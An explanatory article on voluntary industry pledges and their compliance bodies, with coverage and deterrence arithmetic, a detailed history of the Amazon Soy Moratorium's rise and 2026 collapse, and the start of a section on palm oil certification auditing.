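# Voluntary industry pledges with independent compliance bodies: from soy and garments to frontier AI

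## How a pledge with a compliance body is meant to work

A voluntary industry pledge is a public promise by several companies to meet a common standard that the law does not require. For example, grain traders have promised not to buy soy from newly cleared rainforest, clothing brands have promised to make their suppliers' factories safe, and chemical firms have promised to run their plants more carefully than regulations require. The companies that join a pledge are called signatories. Many pledges have a compliance body, an organisation that checks whether the signatories keep their promise.

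Such arrangements are common. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, traces the first ones to Japan in the 1950s and their worldwide spread to the 1990s. By 2010, some 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had joined the largest, ISO 14001, a standard for how a site manages its effects on the environment. Some programmes changed what their members did, others had no effect that researchers could detect, and the same programme could work in one country and fail in another.

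### The five working parts

Any such pledge has a standard, signatories, a compliance body, a sanction and rules for leaving.

The standard is what the signatories promise. It may be a result, such as buying nothing from land cleared after a given date, or a way of working, such as a management system with written procedures. Results are usually easier for outsiders to check. They can use satellite pictures to see whether a field was forest two years ago, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a company takes safety seriously.

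The signatories matter largely for their coverage, the share of the relevant market or activity they account for. A demanding standard costs more to meet, so fewer companies sign. More will sign a lax standard, but it changes little. Potoski and Prakash find no general solution to this tradeoff. One compromise is to offer several grades. LEED, the American green-building label, has four, and builders pick the one whose cost they can justify.

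A compliance body is independent to the extent that signatories do not control its staff, its money, its access to sites and records, or what it publishes. It can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, it may choose its own staff but need the signatories' permission to publish its findings.

A signatory that the compliance body finds in breach can lose membership, insurance, customers or money as a sanction. Competition law limits the choice of sanction, because competitors cannot simply agree to punish a rival. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that courts and enforcement authorities would not accept as self-regulation a scheme designed to shut out innovative competitors. He also argued against reading antitrust law so rigidly that it blocks honest schemes.

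Rules for leaving set how quickly a signatory can withdraw and what it forfeits by doing so. If it forfeits nothing, a company facing a penalty can resign instead of paying, and suffers only embarrassment and lost business. But strict exit rules deter companies from joining, because they may spend heavily on equipment or training to meet the standard, after which the pledge's sponsor can tighten it, knowing that they are stuck. Customers and campaigners fear instead that the sponsor will earn a reputation for strictness and then quietly relax the rules. Potoski and Prakash describe some safeguards against such changes. The timber industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative has a review board of 18 outside experts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members agree.

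### Coverage, and what outsiders can absorb

A pledge can cover what companies buy or what they do themselves. In a buyer pledge, signatories promise not to buy from suppliers who break the standard, as the soy traders did. In a producer pledge, they make promises about their own conduct, as the operators of nuclear power stations did. Companies that don't sign weaken the two kinds of pledge in different ways.

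Suppose 10 of the 100 units sold in a market each year come from suppliers who break a buyer pledge's standard. If the pledge's signatories buy 60 units, outsiders buy the other 40. Outsiders who do not care where their goods come from can take all 10 offending units, so the signatories' purchases meet the standard but every supplier sells as much as before. If signatories buy 95 units, outsiders can take at most 5 of the offending units. The other 5 go unsold, which gives some offending suppliers a reason to change.

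In general:

unsold = max(0, N − (1 − s)M)

Here M is the size of the market, N is the number of non-compliant units in it, and s is the signatories' coverage as a fraction between 0 and 1, so (1 − s)M is everything outsiders buy. The "max" keeps the result at zero when outsiders buy more than N units in total. Units go unsold only once s exceeds 1 − N/M, the share of supply that already complies, which is 90% in the example. The rarer the bad practice is, therefore, the more of the market has to sign before a refusal to buy leaves any units unsold. If 60 of the 100 units had been non-compliant, coverage of 60% would have left 20 of them without a buyer.

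The economists Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram (2008) arrived at the same threshold when studying local climate laws in *Local Solutions to Global Problems*. They call the swapping of customers "reshuffling". In their example, California buys 10% of the world's sea bass and bans any not caught sustainably. If more than 10% of the world catch is already sustainable, sellers send those fish to California and the rest elsewhere, and nobody changes how they fish.

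The formula makes the strong assumption that outsiders switch wholly to non-compliant supply whenever they can get it. It also assumes that total demand is fixed and that buyers and sellers can change trading partners at no cost. These assumptions make it close to a worst case. Real outsiders may be too far away to switch, or may want compliant goods for their own reasons, and if signatories buy enough, suppliers may find it cheaper to make everything to the standard than to run two lines. However, the formula is too optimistic in assuming that signatories can tell compliant units from non-compliant ones.

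Cattle ranching in the Brazilian Amazon shows two limits of such pledges, incomplete market coverage and evasion by suppliers. In 2009 the four largest meatpackers signed the G4 Agreement, which excludes suppliers who clear forest after a cut-off date. Levy (2022), in *Can companies end deforestation?*, used animal transport permits to work out which slaughterhouses the ranchers in each municipality could realistically sell to. Ranchers truck cattle only a limited distance (Levy estimated that a slaughterhouse's average reach was 169 kilometres), so the signatories' market share varied from place to place. The pledges reduced deforestation only where that share was high. Some ranchers also evaded the pledge by passing cattle through an intermediate ranch with a clean record.

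*Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon could be halved* (Levy, Cammelli and colleagues, 2023) estimates that companies' zero-deforestation pledges reduced cattle-driven deforestation by 15% between 2010 and 2018, give or take 8 points. If every firm had adopted and carried out an effective pledge, the reduction could have been 51%, give or take 28 points. The larger figure is a very uncertain projection, but it is consistent with wider coverage preventing more deforestation. The meaning of a coverage figure also depends on what it is a share of. According to the University of Cambridge, the pledges cover 82% of the beef exported from the Brazilian Amazon, but much of the beef eaten in Brazil falls outside them. Soy is closer to the high-coverage case, with pledges covering more than 90% of the region's soy exports.

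Leakage occurs when unwanted activity moves to companies, places or products that a pledge does not cover. It may offset only part of the pledge's effect. For Brazilian soy, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* that clearing elsewhere in the country offsets 43 to 50% of the reduction in deforestation from existing and proposed buyer policies.

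This arithmetic does not carry over directly to a producer pledge. The formula counts goods that lose their buyers, but under a producer pledge nobody refuses to buy anything, so a producer outside the pledge who ignores the standard sells as freely as before. There is also no fixed stock of bad units for outside buyers to take. If companies with 60% of an industry's output actually run safer plants, then 60% of output is safer, which is more than the buyer pledge achieved at the same coverage in the example.

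Companies that don't sign a pledge avoid the cost of meeting its standard, so they can undercut the signatories and grow. Signatories can also shift work to sites the pledge doesn't cover. A legal cap on power-plant emissions in ten north-eastern and mid-Atlantic American states had the same gap at its border. Bushnell and colleagues report projections that for every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide cut by plants inside those states, emissions outside would rise by 18 to 27 tonnes. Where the harm is a rare disaster, market share is a poor guide to risk, because one careless outsider with 5% of the output can cause the accident the pledge is meant to prevent.

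### When keeping the promise pays

Coverage limits what a pledge can achieve if signatories keep it. Whether they keep it is another matter, and the simplest account treats the decision as a bet. Let p be the chance that the compliance body detects a breach, L the loss to the company if caught, and G its gain from the breach. Keeping the promise is the better bet when

p × L > G

A hypothetical manufacturer saves $2 million a year by skipping a safety test it promised to run. Inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing within the year, and getting caught would cost the company $5 million in lost orders. The expected loss is only $500,000, so cheating is profitable. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing, the expected loss would rise to $2.5 million and cheating would no longer be profitable. The pledge's sponsors could instead raise the penalty, but with a 10% chance of detection it would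 have to exceed $20 million, and a company facing that penalty might well prefer to leave the pledge.

L includes only the losses that actually follow when a breach is caught. Suppose the better inspectors catch half of all breaches, but a committee of fellow signatories excuses half of the offenders caught. The expected loss then falls to $1.25 million, which makes cheating profitable again.

All this assumes that a company calculates its interests and breaks its promise on purpose. Potoski and Prakash also give two other explanations. The first, which sociologists favour, puts more weight on norms. Firms in the same trade learn from each other what decent conduct looks like, and concern for their standing among peers deters some violations, as a fine would. The United Nations Global Compact, a corporate-responsibility programme, relies mainly on that kind of learning. The second explanation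 is that some members, often small suppliers, join because a big customer insisted and lack the managers or know-how to comply. These companies need training, and a larger penalty would do little to help them comply.

### Who does the checking

The chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on who does the checking. Auditors distinguish three types of audit, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces from ISO. In a first-party audit, the company checks itself or pays someone to do so for internal purposes. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the company, typically a customer, checks it. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation, such as a certifier or a government agency, checks it.

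Even an internal auditor counts as independent if he or she has no responsibility for the activity under audit. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, quotes ISO's definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process", and that definition covers all three kinds of audit.

A company's own staff know where things go wrong and can check every day, but they answer to the managers whom a bad finding would embarrass. A customer's inspectors have some leverage because the customer can buy elsewhere, but the customer also wants its goods on time. Inspectors from a trade association work for the company's peers, who may want problems fixed or may want them kept quiet. None of these checks is a third-party audit. A third-party auditor avoids these particular conflicts, but can still have one of its own if the company under audit chooses and pays it.

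### Pledges as clubs

In an influential account, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) use the economics of clubs to explain why a company would pay to join a pledge. A club good is something that many people can enjoy at once but that its owner can deny to outsiders, such as a golf course or a toll bridge. A public good, such as clean air, is available to everyone, whether or not they paid for it. Companies that sign a pledge help produce a public good, and in return they get a club good, a badge that only signatories may use. Most of what they pay for membership is the cost of meeting the standard.

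The badge has value because outsiders cannot see how a company runs its factories. Some customers, lenders and regulators would favour careful companies over careless ones if they could tell them apart, but a company's own assurances do not help much, since it can drop them whenever it likes. A shared rulebook is harder to change. Audits, disclosure and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash call the club's "swords", give people further reason to trust it. More members make the badge better known, but if every company has it, it no longer distinguishes any of them. In a formal model also titled *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen weigh this effect against the opposite problem, that companies which stay out leave the others to supply the public good.

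Joining a voluntary programme sometimes brings the intended rewards. Potoski and Prakash report that under 33/50, an American government programme, inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participating firms and rose by 8% for the rest, although the Environmental Protection Agency had promised participants no favours. Shoppers seem to reward membership less reliably. In one study cited in the same review, women were more likely to buy clothes after reading that the maker belonged to a scheme to cut water pollution, but men and outlet-store customers were not. Stakeholders may also punish a company for staying out without rewarding it for joining, so membership can feel like a burden to managers. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash found that the government-run programmes offering the most regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members, which they attribute to how agencies design the programmes.

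The club account explains the value of a badge better than the value of an industry's reputation. If the public distrusts chemical makers as a group, a pledge that restores trust helps all of them, including those that never signed. A company that enjoys the reputation or safety a pledge produces without bearing its cost is a free rider. Nash observes that companies get many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it, so an association that starts policing its members may drive some away. Some associations make the pledge a condition of membership anyway. Large companies often take the lead, since they lose most when the industry's reputation suffers.

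Companies can also free-ride by joining a pledge without keeping it. A company with a poor record may have more to gain from being seen as a member than one with a good record, and if nobody checks compliance, it can join without changing much. A pledge with weak checks may therefore attract mostly poor performers. Economists call this adverse selection, and researchers have reported it in the American chemical industry's programme.

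Potoski and Prakash point out that a pledge may do more good by attracting weak performers and improving them than by certifying companies that were already careful. Because who joins affects the results, simply comparing members with non-members proves little. Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better with regulation, but that could be because joining changed them or because cleaner companies were more likely to join. Measuring a pledge's effect requires knowing what the same companies would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly outside an experiment.

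### The threat of law

Companies seldom take on these costs unprompted. In Nash's account, codes of conduct appear in industries that citizens and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control, and legislators are also most likely to step in there. A pledge can head off a law by making the industry seem able to police itself, and even a hollow pledge may calm the public for a while. Potoski and Prakash accept that this happens and that some programmes are "greenwashes" with no real obligations. But they doubt that avoiding regulation explains every pledge, because environmental groups, which have no wish to spare companies regulation, also set up pledges. A pledge that began as a way to block a law can also become serious later.

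The threat also matters after the signing. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied the chemical programme, concludes that effective programmes use either the threat of regulation or the coercive power of campaigning organisations to discipline their members. He says they also have impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. Depending on the threat of regulation is partly self-defeating, because a pledge that convinces legislators that no law is necessary removes one of the pressures on its signatories to comply. After that, the loss for a breach has to come from customers, insurers, campaigners or the signatories themselves.

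## The Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 to 2026

Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, the companies that bought most of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon agreed in 2006 to refuse soy from newly cleared land, even if the farmer had cleared it legally. According to most of the research, the moratorium saved a large area of forest, although some of the clearing probably moved elsewhere. It collapsed in early 2026, when the big traders left to keep their tax breaks.

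### A boycott threat and a cutoff date

In the early 2000s, soy was a major cause of forest clearing in the Amazon, and Greenpeace campaigned against the companies that traded it. According to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026), the campaign nearly set off a widespread boycott by large buyers, especially in Europe.

Two trade associations, Abiove for the vegetable oil industry and ANEC for grain exporters, responded by creating the moratorium. The signatories promised not to buy or finance soy from Amazon land cleared after a cutoff date. Mongabay's *Brazil soy deal that curbs Amazon deforestation to be suspended in 2026* (2025) lists Cargill, Bunge, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus among them.

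Coverage was high from the beginning. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the traders who carried out the moratorium bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy. Rajão and colleagues put the share at about 60%, but they count only the large multinational signatories, which may explain the gap.

The parties at first treated the moratorium as temporary and renewed it for short periods. In 2016 they agreed to continue it indefinitely, until other protections for the forest made it unnecessary.

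The original cutoff date was 24 July 2006. The parties later moved it to 22 July 2008 to match a date in the Forest Code, the federal law that sets how much forest a landowner must keep. Sharing a date made the moratorium easier to reconcile with the law. It also allowed farmers who had cleared forest during the pledge's first two years to sell to the signatories.

### From satellite picture to blocked farm

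The moratorium's compliance body was the Soy Working Group. Traders and their associations sat on it alongside environmental organisations, including Greenpeace and WWF. Brazil's Ministry of the Environment also took part.

The group started its monitoring with yearly satellite maps of Amazon forest clearing from INPE, Brazil's space research institute, which it used to find patches cleared after the cutoff. It then checked images from the growing season to see which of those patches had soy on them. Patches that had become cattle pasture did not break the rule. The group laid the results over a map of property boundaries to see whose farm each soy patch was on.

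Rajão and colleagues report that the group blocked farms that had cleared more than 25 hectares and planted soy on the land. A farmer who cleared 20 hectares stayed under the threshold. The block applied to the whole property, so a farmer with 1,000 hectares of old soy fields who felled 40 hectares of forest and planted soy there could not sell any of the crop to signatories. This made the penalty much larger than the value of the new field, and it stopped farmers from selling the "clean" part of a harvest to signatories and the rest to someone else.

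In the last step, auditors compared the traders' purchases with the list of blocked farms, because satellites can show what a farmer planted but not who bought the crop.

Because every signatory used the same list, none had to build its own system for tracing soy. Rausch and colleagues think this is a major reason compliance was high. The antitrust authority later objected to the shared list because competitors were pooling information about their suppliers.

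The Working Group was not fully independent because the signatories helped run it. But they could not easily hide a cleared field from a public institute's satellite maps, and the campaigners in the group could resume campaigning at any time. A trader caught buying from a blocked farm risked trouble with the European customers whose boycott threat had started the pledge.

The sanction was milder for farmers than it sounds. In the 2022/23 season, the group blocked about 2,000 farms, 5% of the total, which had 250,000 hectares of noncompliant soy. That was only around 3% of the Amazon's soy area, so by the coverage formula, outside buyers could have absorbed all of it. Blocked farmers did find other buyers, often cooperatives and smaller traders, but Rajão and colleagues say these usually paid less, which made further clearing less attractive.

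### What happened to the forest

The most direct test of the moratorium is to check what kind of land new soy fields replaced. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Holly Gibbs and colleagues, 2015) compared maps of soy expansion with maps of forest clearing and found that nearly 30% of new soy in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the pledge. Afterwards the share fell almost to zero. Farmers had 1.6 million hectares of soy in the Amazon in 2006 and added another 6 million by 2024. Rajão and colleagues estimate that 4% of that addition was planted on former forest. The share of new soy replacing forest stayed low even under President Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022), whose government weakened environmental enforcement.

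So soy growers largely stopped planting on newly felled forest, but that doesn't establish how much forest survived as a result. Growers could still expand because between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of cleared land were already available, according to Rausch and colleagues. If a rancher sold old pasture to a soy grower and cleared forest further out for his cattle, a study of soy fields would miss that clearing.

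Clearing fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022 in the monitored municipalities, while the area planted with soy grew by 344%, according to INPE data cited in TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. Defenders of the moratorium often quote these numbers, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from the effects of other policies and events in those years, including the government's own efforts.

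Robert Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020). They first compared how clearing had changed on Amazon land suited to soy with how it had changed on land where soy grows badly. Stricter policing of the whole region should affect both kinds of land, so this comparison largely removes its effect. They then made the same comparison in the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna that the moratorium did not cover, and subtracted the Cerrado's difference from the Amazon's. This also removes the effect of, for example, a fall in the world soy price, which should reduce clearing on good soy land in both regions.

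Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual clearing in the Amazon fell by 5 hectares per thousand on good soy land and by 3 on poor soy land, a difference of 2. If the corresponding difference in the Cerrado was 0.5, the moratorium's estimated effect is the remaining 1.5 hectares per thousand.

In its first ten years, the moratorium reduced deforestation by an estimated 35%, or 1.8 million hectares, in areas at risk from soy expansion. Some of the forest saved was outside soy farms, and so beyond the properties that the Working Group could block. A likely reason is that people clear frontier land partly in the hope of selling it to soy growers later, and the moratorium made such land less valuable.

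The comparison is valid only if the moratorium did not affect clearing in the Cerrado. If it pushed some clearing there, losses in the Cerrado would be higher than they otherwise would have been, and the method would overstate what the moratorium achieved. Villoria and colleagues estimated leakage of 43 to 50%, which suggests that this matters. Applied to the 1.8 million hectares, that rate would leave a net saving of 0.9 to 1 million, which is still a lot of forest for a voluntary pledge. This is only a rough guide, because their estimate comes from an economic model and is not for the moratorium alone.

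A study by the Brazilian Institute for Competition and Innovation (IBCI) concluded the opposite, that the moratorium had not reduced deforestation in the Amazon. A farm lobby submitted it to the Supreme Court as technical evidence. Specialists interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) disputed the analysis, citing flaws in its method. The study is weak grounds for setting aside the earlier work, because a litigant is using it to argue a case and other researchers contest it.

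In an analysis published in *Science* in July 2026, Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the moratorium will lead to 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) of additional clearing over ten years, compared with a future in which it had continued. That is roughly 17% of the area cleared across the Brazilian Amazon in the past decade. The additional clearing would release about 745 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, close to Canada's annual emissions.

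The projection carries the 2020 estimate of the moratorium's effect forward, so it is not an independent check on that estimate. Rausch and Gibbs worked on both studies, and Heilmayr advised on the method of the new one. The projection also does not account for recent changes such as the growth of the biofuel industry in the Amazon.

The analysis also has close ties to the moratorium's defenders. WWF-Switzerland funded it. One contributor, Tiago Reis, is an analyst at WWF-Brazil, according to Superinteressante's *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia*. Another, Cristiane Mazzetti, coordinates Greenpeace Brazil's work on deforestation, according to Gazeta News' *Ambientalistas criticam decisão do STF sobre Moratória da Soja* (2026). Both organisations belonged to the Soy Working Group and filed arguments in the Supreme Court case. The contributors disclose the funding and the organisations'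 roles, and have published their data and code so others can rerun the analysis. But their measurements probably deserve more weight than their account of why people opposed the moratorium.

### The producers' case

Farmers' main complaint was that the moratorium punished them for clearing land legally. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) explains that the Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their land as forest but lets them clear the rest. Someone with 1,000 hectares of forest could therefore clear 200 with a permit and plant soy, but the largest buyers in the region would refuse it. Aprosoja and Famato, two farmers' associations, also told Dialogue Earth that the moratorium limited the state's ability to set its own rules on deforestation.

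This description of the rule is correct, but how many people it hurt is disputed. According to Abiove, 97% of the clearing on blocked farms was unauthorised, so most of the listed farmers had apparently broken the law as well as the pledge. Abiove was a defendant in the antitrust case and had reason to publicise that number, but Rausch and colleagues also find that most clearing after the 2008 cutoff violated the Forest Code.

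They estimate that the moratorium kept soy off about 739,000 hectares of suitable land that owners had cleared legally after 2008. They describe this as a small area, but it equals roughly 8 to 10% of the land under soy in the Amazon, and its owners had a genuine grievance. Much of it lies on properties that do not currently grow soy, so the people with most to gain from the end of the moratorium may be landowners who want to start growing soy or sell to someone who will.

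Existing soy farmers seem to have had room to expand. Rausch and colleagues calculate that they could have added 1.7 million hectares of soy, an increase of nearly 20%, on eligible land they already owned. The same farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that their owners could legally clear. Rajão and colleagues give a much higher figure of 835,000 hectares of forest beyond the legal minimum on properties with soy. The 13 million hectares in their paper's title is roughly all the native vegetation on those properties, most of which the law already protects.

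The second complaint was that the moratorium was a cartel. Competing buyers with most of the market had agreed on which suppliers to refuse and shared a list of them, which sounds much like a collective boycott. A palm oil pledge in Indonesia had already faced similar antitrust objections. But buyers in a cartel normally want to pay less, and Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the average prices farmers received in areas under the moratorium and in nearby areas outside it.

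That finding is good evidence against price-fixing, but weak evidence of how the blocked farmers fared. They were 5% of the total, so even a steep discount on their soy would barely move the average. Rajão and colleagues say that these farmers usually did sell for less. The moratorium seems to have cost most growers little or nothing while imposing some cost on a minority, which any effective sanction must do.

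José Antonio Dias Toffoli, a Supreme Court justice who regarded the moratorium as a cartel, also said that it harmed small and medium-sized growers while leaving large ones untouched. He doubted that it protected the environment, because an owner who could not sell soy from a cleared field could grow something else there. The moratorium did cover only soy, but one reply is that soy was the most profitable use of much of this land, so ruling it out made clearing less profitable even if other uses remained. The 2020 results fit this explanation.

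Rausch and colleagues infer from these modest costs that the opposition came at least partly from people with an interest in frontier expansion. Reis more bluntly blames land speculators. This is plausible, but it is based on who stood to gain rather than on direct evidence about who lobbied.

### The tax law, the antitrust case and the exit

The challenge that brought down the moratorium came from Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest grain-producing state. In 2024 the state passed Law 12,709, which denies tax incentives and grants of public land to companies that join agreements restricting farming more than Brazilian law does. Paulo Araújo, the state deputy who argued for the bill, said the law would make room for companies that respected the sovereignty of Brazil's laws. The state of Rondônia passed a similar law.

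Companies could still join the moratorium under the law, but members would lose their tax benefits from Mato Grosso. Costa (2026), in *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*, reports that companies in the moratorium had received 4.7 billion reais in these benefits between 2019 and 2024, or nearly 800 million a year. The pledge itself had no penalty for leaving, and a trader that stayed while its competitors left would have had to compete without the tax breaks they kept.

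The Communist Party of Brazil challenged the law in the Supreme Court. Justice Flávio Dino suspended it on 26 December 2024, days before it was due to take effect, as Fachin (2025) recounts in his vote. On 28 April 2025 Dino partly lifted the suspension, restoring the tax provision from 1 January 2026. He reasoned, in a passage Toffoli quotes in his own vote, that a private agreement could not bind the state, which was free to base its tax incentives on other criteria.

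That gave the traders eight months' notice. Meanwhile, the moratorium was also under attack in Brasília, where the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress had complained to CADE, Brazil's antitrust authority. The committee's chairman, Rodolfo Nogueira, is a soy producer, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026).

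On 18 August 2025, CADE's investigators opened a case against Abiove, ANEC and about 30 trading companies. Without waiting for its outcome, they ordered the Working Group to stop collecting and sharing information about soy sales, stop its audits and take its documents off the internet. Companies that lost the case could be fined up to 20% of a year's turnover. In a technical note, CADE called the moratorium "private self-regulation without legal provision", as All About Feed's *Brazil soy pact overturned* reported.

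A federal court blocked the order a week later. The judge thought it disproportionate and premature for a single official to dismantle an agreement in place since 2006 when CADE's full tribunal had not yet discussed the matter.

On 30 September, the tribunal upheld the order but suspended it until the end of the year to give companies and public bodies time to talk. Carlos Jacques, the commissioner in charge of the case, had wanted it to apply at once. According to CADE's account of the hearing, he argued that exchanging information about suppliers and sales volumes could harm competition in the long run even if the companies never discussed prices. Monitoring like the moratorium's can hardly avoid exchanging information about suppliers, since it uses a shared list of blocked farms.

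In November Dino suspended every court and administrative case about the moratorium, including CADE's, pending a Supreme Court ruling. The antitrust case was therefore still suspended when the tax law took effect as scheduled on 1 January 2026.

The companies left that month. Abiove said individual members could stay in the moratorium if they gave up Mato Grosso's tax breaks. By July, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026), the moratorium's website listed no companies as signatories. The antitrust case may have made the decision easier, since leaving an alleged cartel reduces a company's legal risk. But the tax law seems to have been decisive, given the timing and how Abiove described the choice.

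### The Supreme Court's ruling

The Supreme Court began hearing the case in March 2026 and paused so that the parties could try to settle. They did not reach a settlement, and the court ruled on 12 August. A majority held that the moratorium was constitutional. A majority also held that states could withhold tax incentives from companies that took part in it.

Dino, whose opinion prevailed, saw no contradiction between companies' freedom to choose whom they buy from and states' freedom to set conditions for tax breaks. He wrote that the moratorium was a legitimate use of private freedom to protect the environment and in no way breached competition law, and he said that nothing prevented it from continuing. Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026) reports that Toffoli, Luiz Fux and André Mendonça dissented on the moratorium's validity because they thought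 CADE should decide the question.

Edson Fachin, the court's president, was the only justice to find the state laws unconstitutional. He argued that governments should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law demands. Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, Angela Barbarulo, made much the same objection to AP. The court did require states to wait until the following year or for 90 days, depending on the case, before withdrawing the incentives, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais*.

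The most important part of the ruling in practice favored the farmers by letting states set their own criteria for tax incentives. Rodrigo Bressane, a lawyer interviewed for AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code*, welcomed that decision. Abiove welcomed the end of years of legal uncertainty, but AP noted that Abiove referred to the moratorium in the past tense.

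The ruling also ended the antitrust case. According to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an account by the law firm Lefosse, CADE dismissed the case in September without deciding whether the moratorium had broken competition law. Aprosoja-MT, the association of soy and maize growers in Mato Grosso, asked CADE to continue parts of the investigation. CADE refused on 7 October, closed the case permanently and fined the association 250,000 reais for delaying tactics, though a federal court suspended collection of the fine a week later. The Supreme Court considered the moratorium lawful, but companies planning a similar agreement in Brazil still lack a competition authority's analysis of which kinds of information they may share, which would be more useful than the court's view for designing a monitoring system.

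### Proposed replacements

Abiove told Dialogue Earth that it will keep meeting "the rigorous demands of global markets". Most of the companies that left still have public commitments to reduce deforestation in their supply chains. Rausch and colleagues doubt that separate commitments can replace the moratorium, because each company would have to pay for its own monitoring and would apply its own rules, and some would gradually drop out, which would allow reshuffling.

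Reis expects soy free of deforestation to go to the European Union, which he says takes 15% of Brazil's production, while soy for Brazil and Asia is not checked. Most growers could supply Europe from land they cleared long ago.

The soy industry favours stronger enforcement of the Forest Code. The Green Grains Protocol, led by Brazil's federal prosecutors, is the nearest thing to a working scheme. Each company monitors its own purchases under common rules and hires auditors to check a sample of those purchases. In July 2026 the protocol operated only in the state of Pará, and its backers were trying to extend it nationwide.

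The protocol could do some good, since as many as a quarter of soy properties have illegal clearing on them. But unlike the moratorium, it lets companies choose and pay the auditors, and it has no single list that every trader must use. It also targets only illegal clearing, which an owner can often legalize afterward under the Forest Code. Under the moratorium, land cleared after July 2008 stayed ineligible permanently, so a speculator had no reason to clear it and wait. Rausch and colleagues therefore want companies to combine the protocol with a zero-deforestation pledge.

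Others have suggested keeping the moratorium but moving its cutoff to 2020, the date in the European Union's deforestation law. That would be simpler for exporters. But it would also be the second change to the date, and landowners might reasonably expect a third. *Reviver a Moratória da Soja* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) instead proposes reviving the moratorium and closing its loopholes.

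The most developed proposal comes from Rausch and colleagues. They suggest that campaigners and trade associations jointly oversee an independent monitoring system. Alternatively, the government could publish a list of all rural properties with no clearing since 2008, which a 2023 decree already authorises the environment ministry to do. A public list would cover cattle and maize as well as soy, and could extend to the Cerrado. It might also ease the antitrust problem, because traders could consult it without exchanging anything with each other. But traders would still need a reason to use it, which Rausch and colleagues think has to come from buyers and lenders abroad, as it did in 2006.

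Foreign governments have also started to apply some pressure. In June 2026, the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision that provided the legal basis for a 25% tariff on Brazil. The office argued that the state was removing companies' incentive to limit deforestation and so giving Brazilian exports an unfair advantage.

For now, though, the tax laws favour the weaker replacements. A trader in Mato Grosso can join a scheme that enforces the Forest Code and keep its tax incentives, but it risks losing them if it signs anything stricter. It may also risk them by adopting a stricter policy on its own. The parties that challenged the law told the Supreme Court that it also covers companies whose internal purchasing policies avoid crops from recently cleared land (STF, 2025).

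## Palm oil certification and the problem of paid auditors

The main sustainability scheme for palm oil, run by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), sends auditors to individual plantations, whereas the soy moratorium relied on satellite monitoring of a whole region. Each plantation company chooses and pays its own auditor. Certification has slowed the loss of remaining forest on certified plantations in Indonesia, but most had little left, and campaigners have found audits that missed or concealed serious violations. The best evidence on how much the payment arrangement matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

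### Members, auditors and complaints

The RSPO dates from 2004 and has seven groups of members: growers, processors and traders, consumer goods manufacturers, retailers, banks and investors, environmental organisations, and social or development organisations. It has 6,280 members in 103 countries, according to RSPO's *Certified sustainable palm oil market share signals potential for 40* (2026).

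To be certified, growers must meet the RSPO's Principles and Criteria. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in force at the time of the study. For plantings since November 2005, growers could not clear primary forest or areas of high conservation value. They also needed local communities' consent and had to avoid using fire. But they could still clear logged or degraded forest in many places, a compromise between the companies and campaigners who negotiated the rules. The RSPO added stricter zero-deforestation rules in late 2018. In Eco-Business' *New RSPO rules for sustainable palm oil certification raises concern over deforestation*, the Rainforest Action Network complains that a later revision loosened them.

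A plantation needs a working mill before it can get a certificate. The company announces that it intends to certify the mill and the land that supplies it, and a certification body, usually a commercial auditing firm, sends auditors to check the plantation against the standard. In Indonesia the process took about ten months on average. The RSPO publishes the audit reports, including maps of plantation boundaries, which is more than most growers disclose. But it does not require growers to publish the boundaries of the conservation areas inside their plantations, so outsiders cannot check whether those areas have been cleared.

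An accreditation body called ASI oversees the certification bodies, which compete for business from the companies they audit. Those companies select and pay their own auditors, as acknowledged in RSPO (2024) minutes. The audits count as third-party audits, but the auditor depends on the grower for its next contract.

Anyone who believes a member has broken the rules can file a complaint, which goes to a complaints panel. The RSPO can also require growers to compensate for forest they cleared in violation of the standard, and since 2010 it has penalised those who develop new land without first assessing its conservation value.

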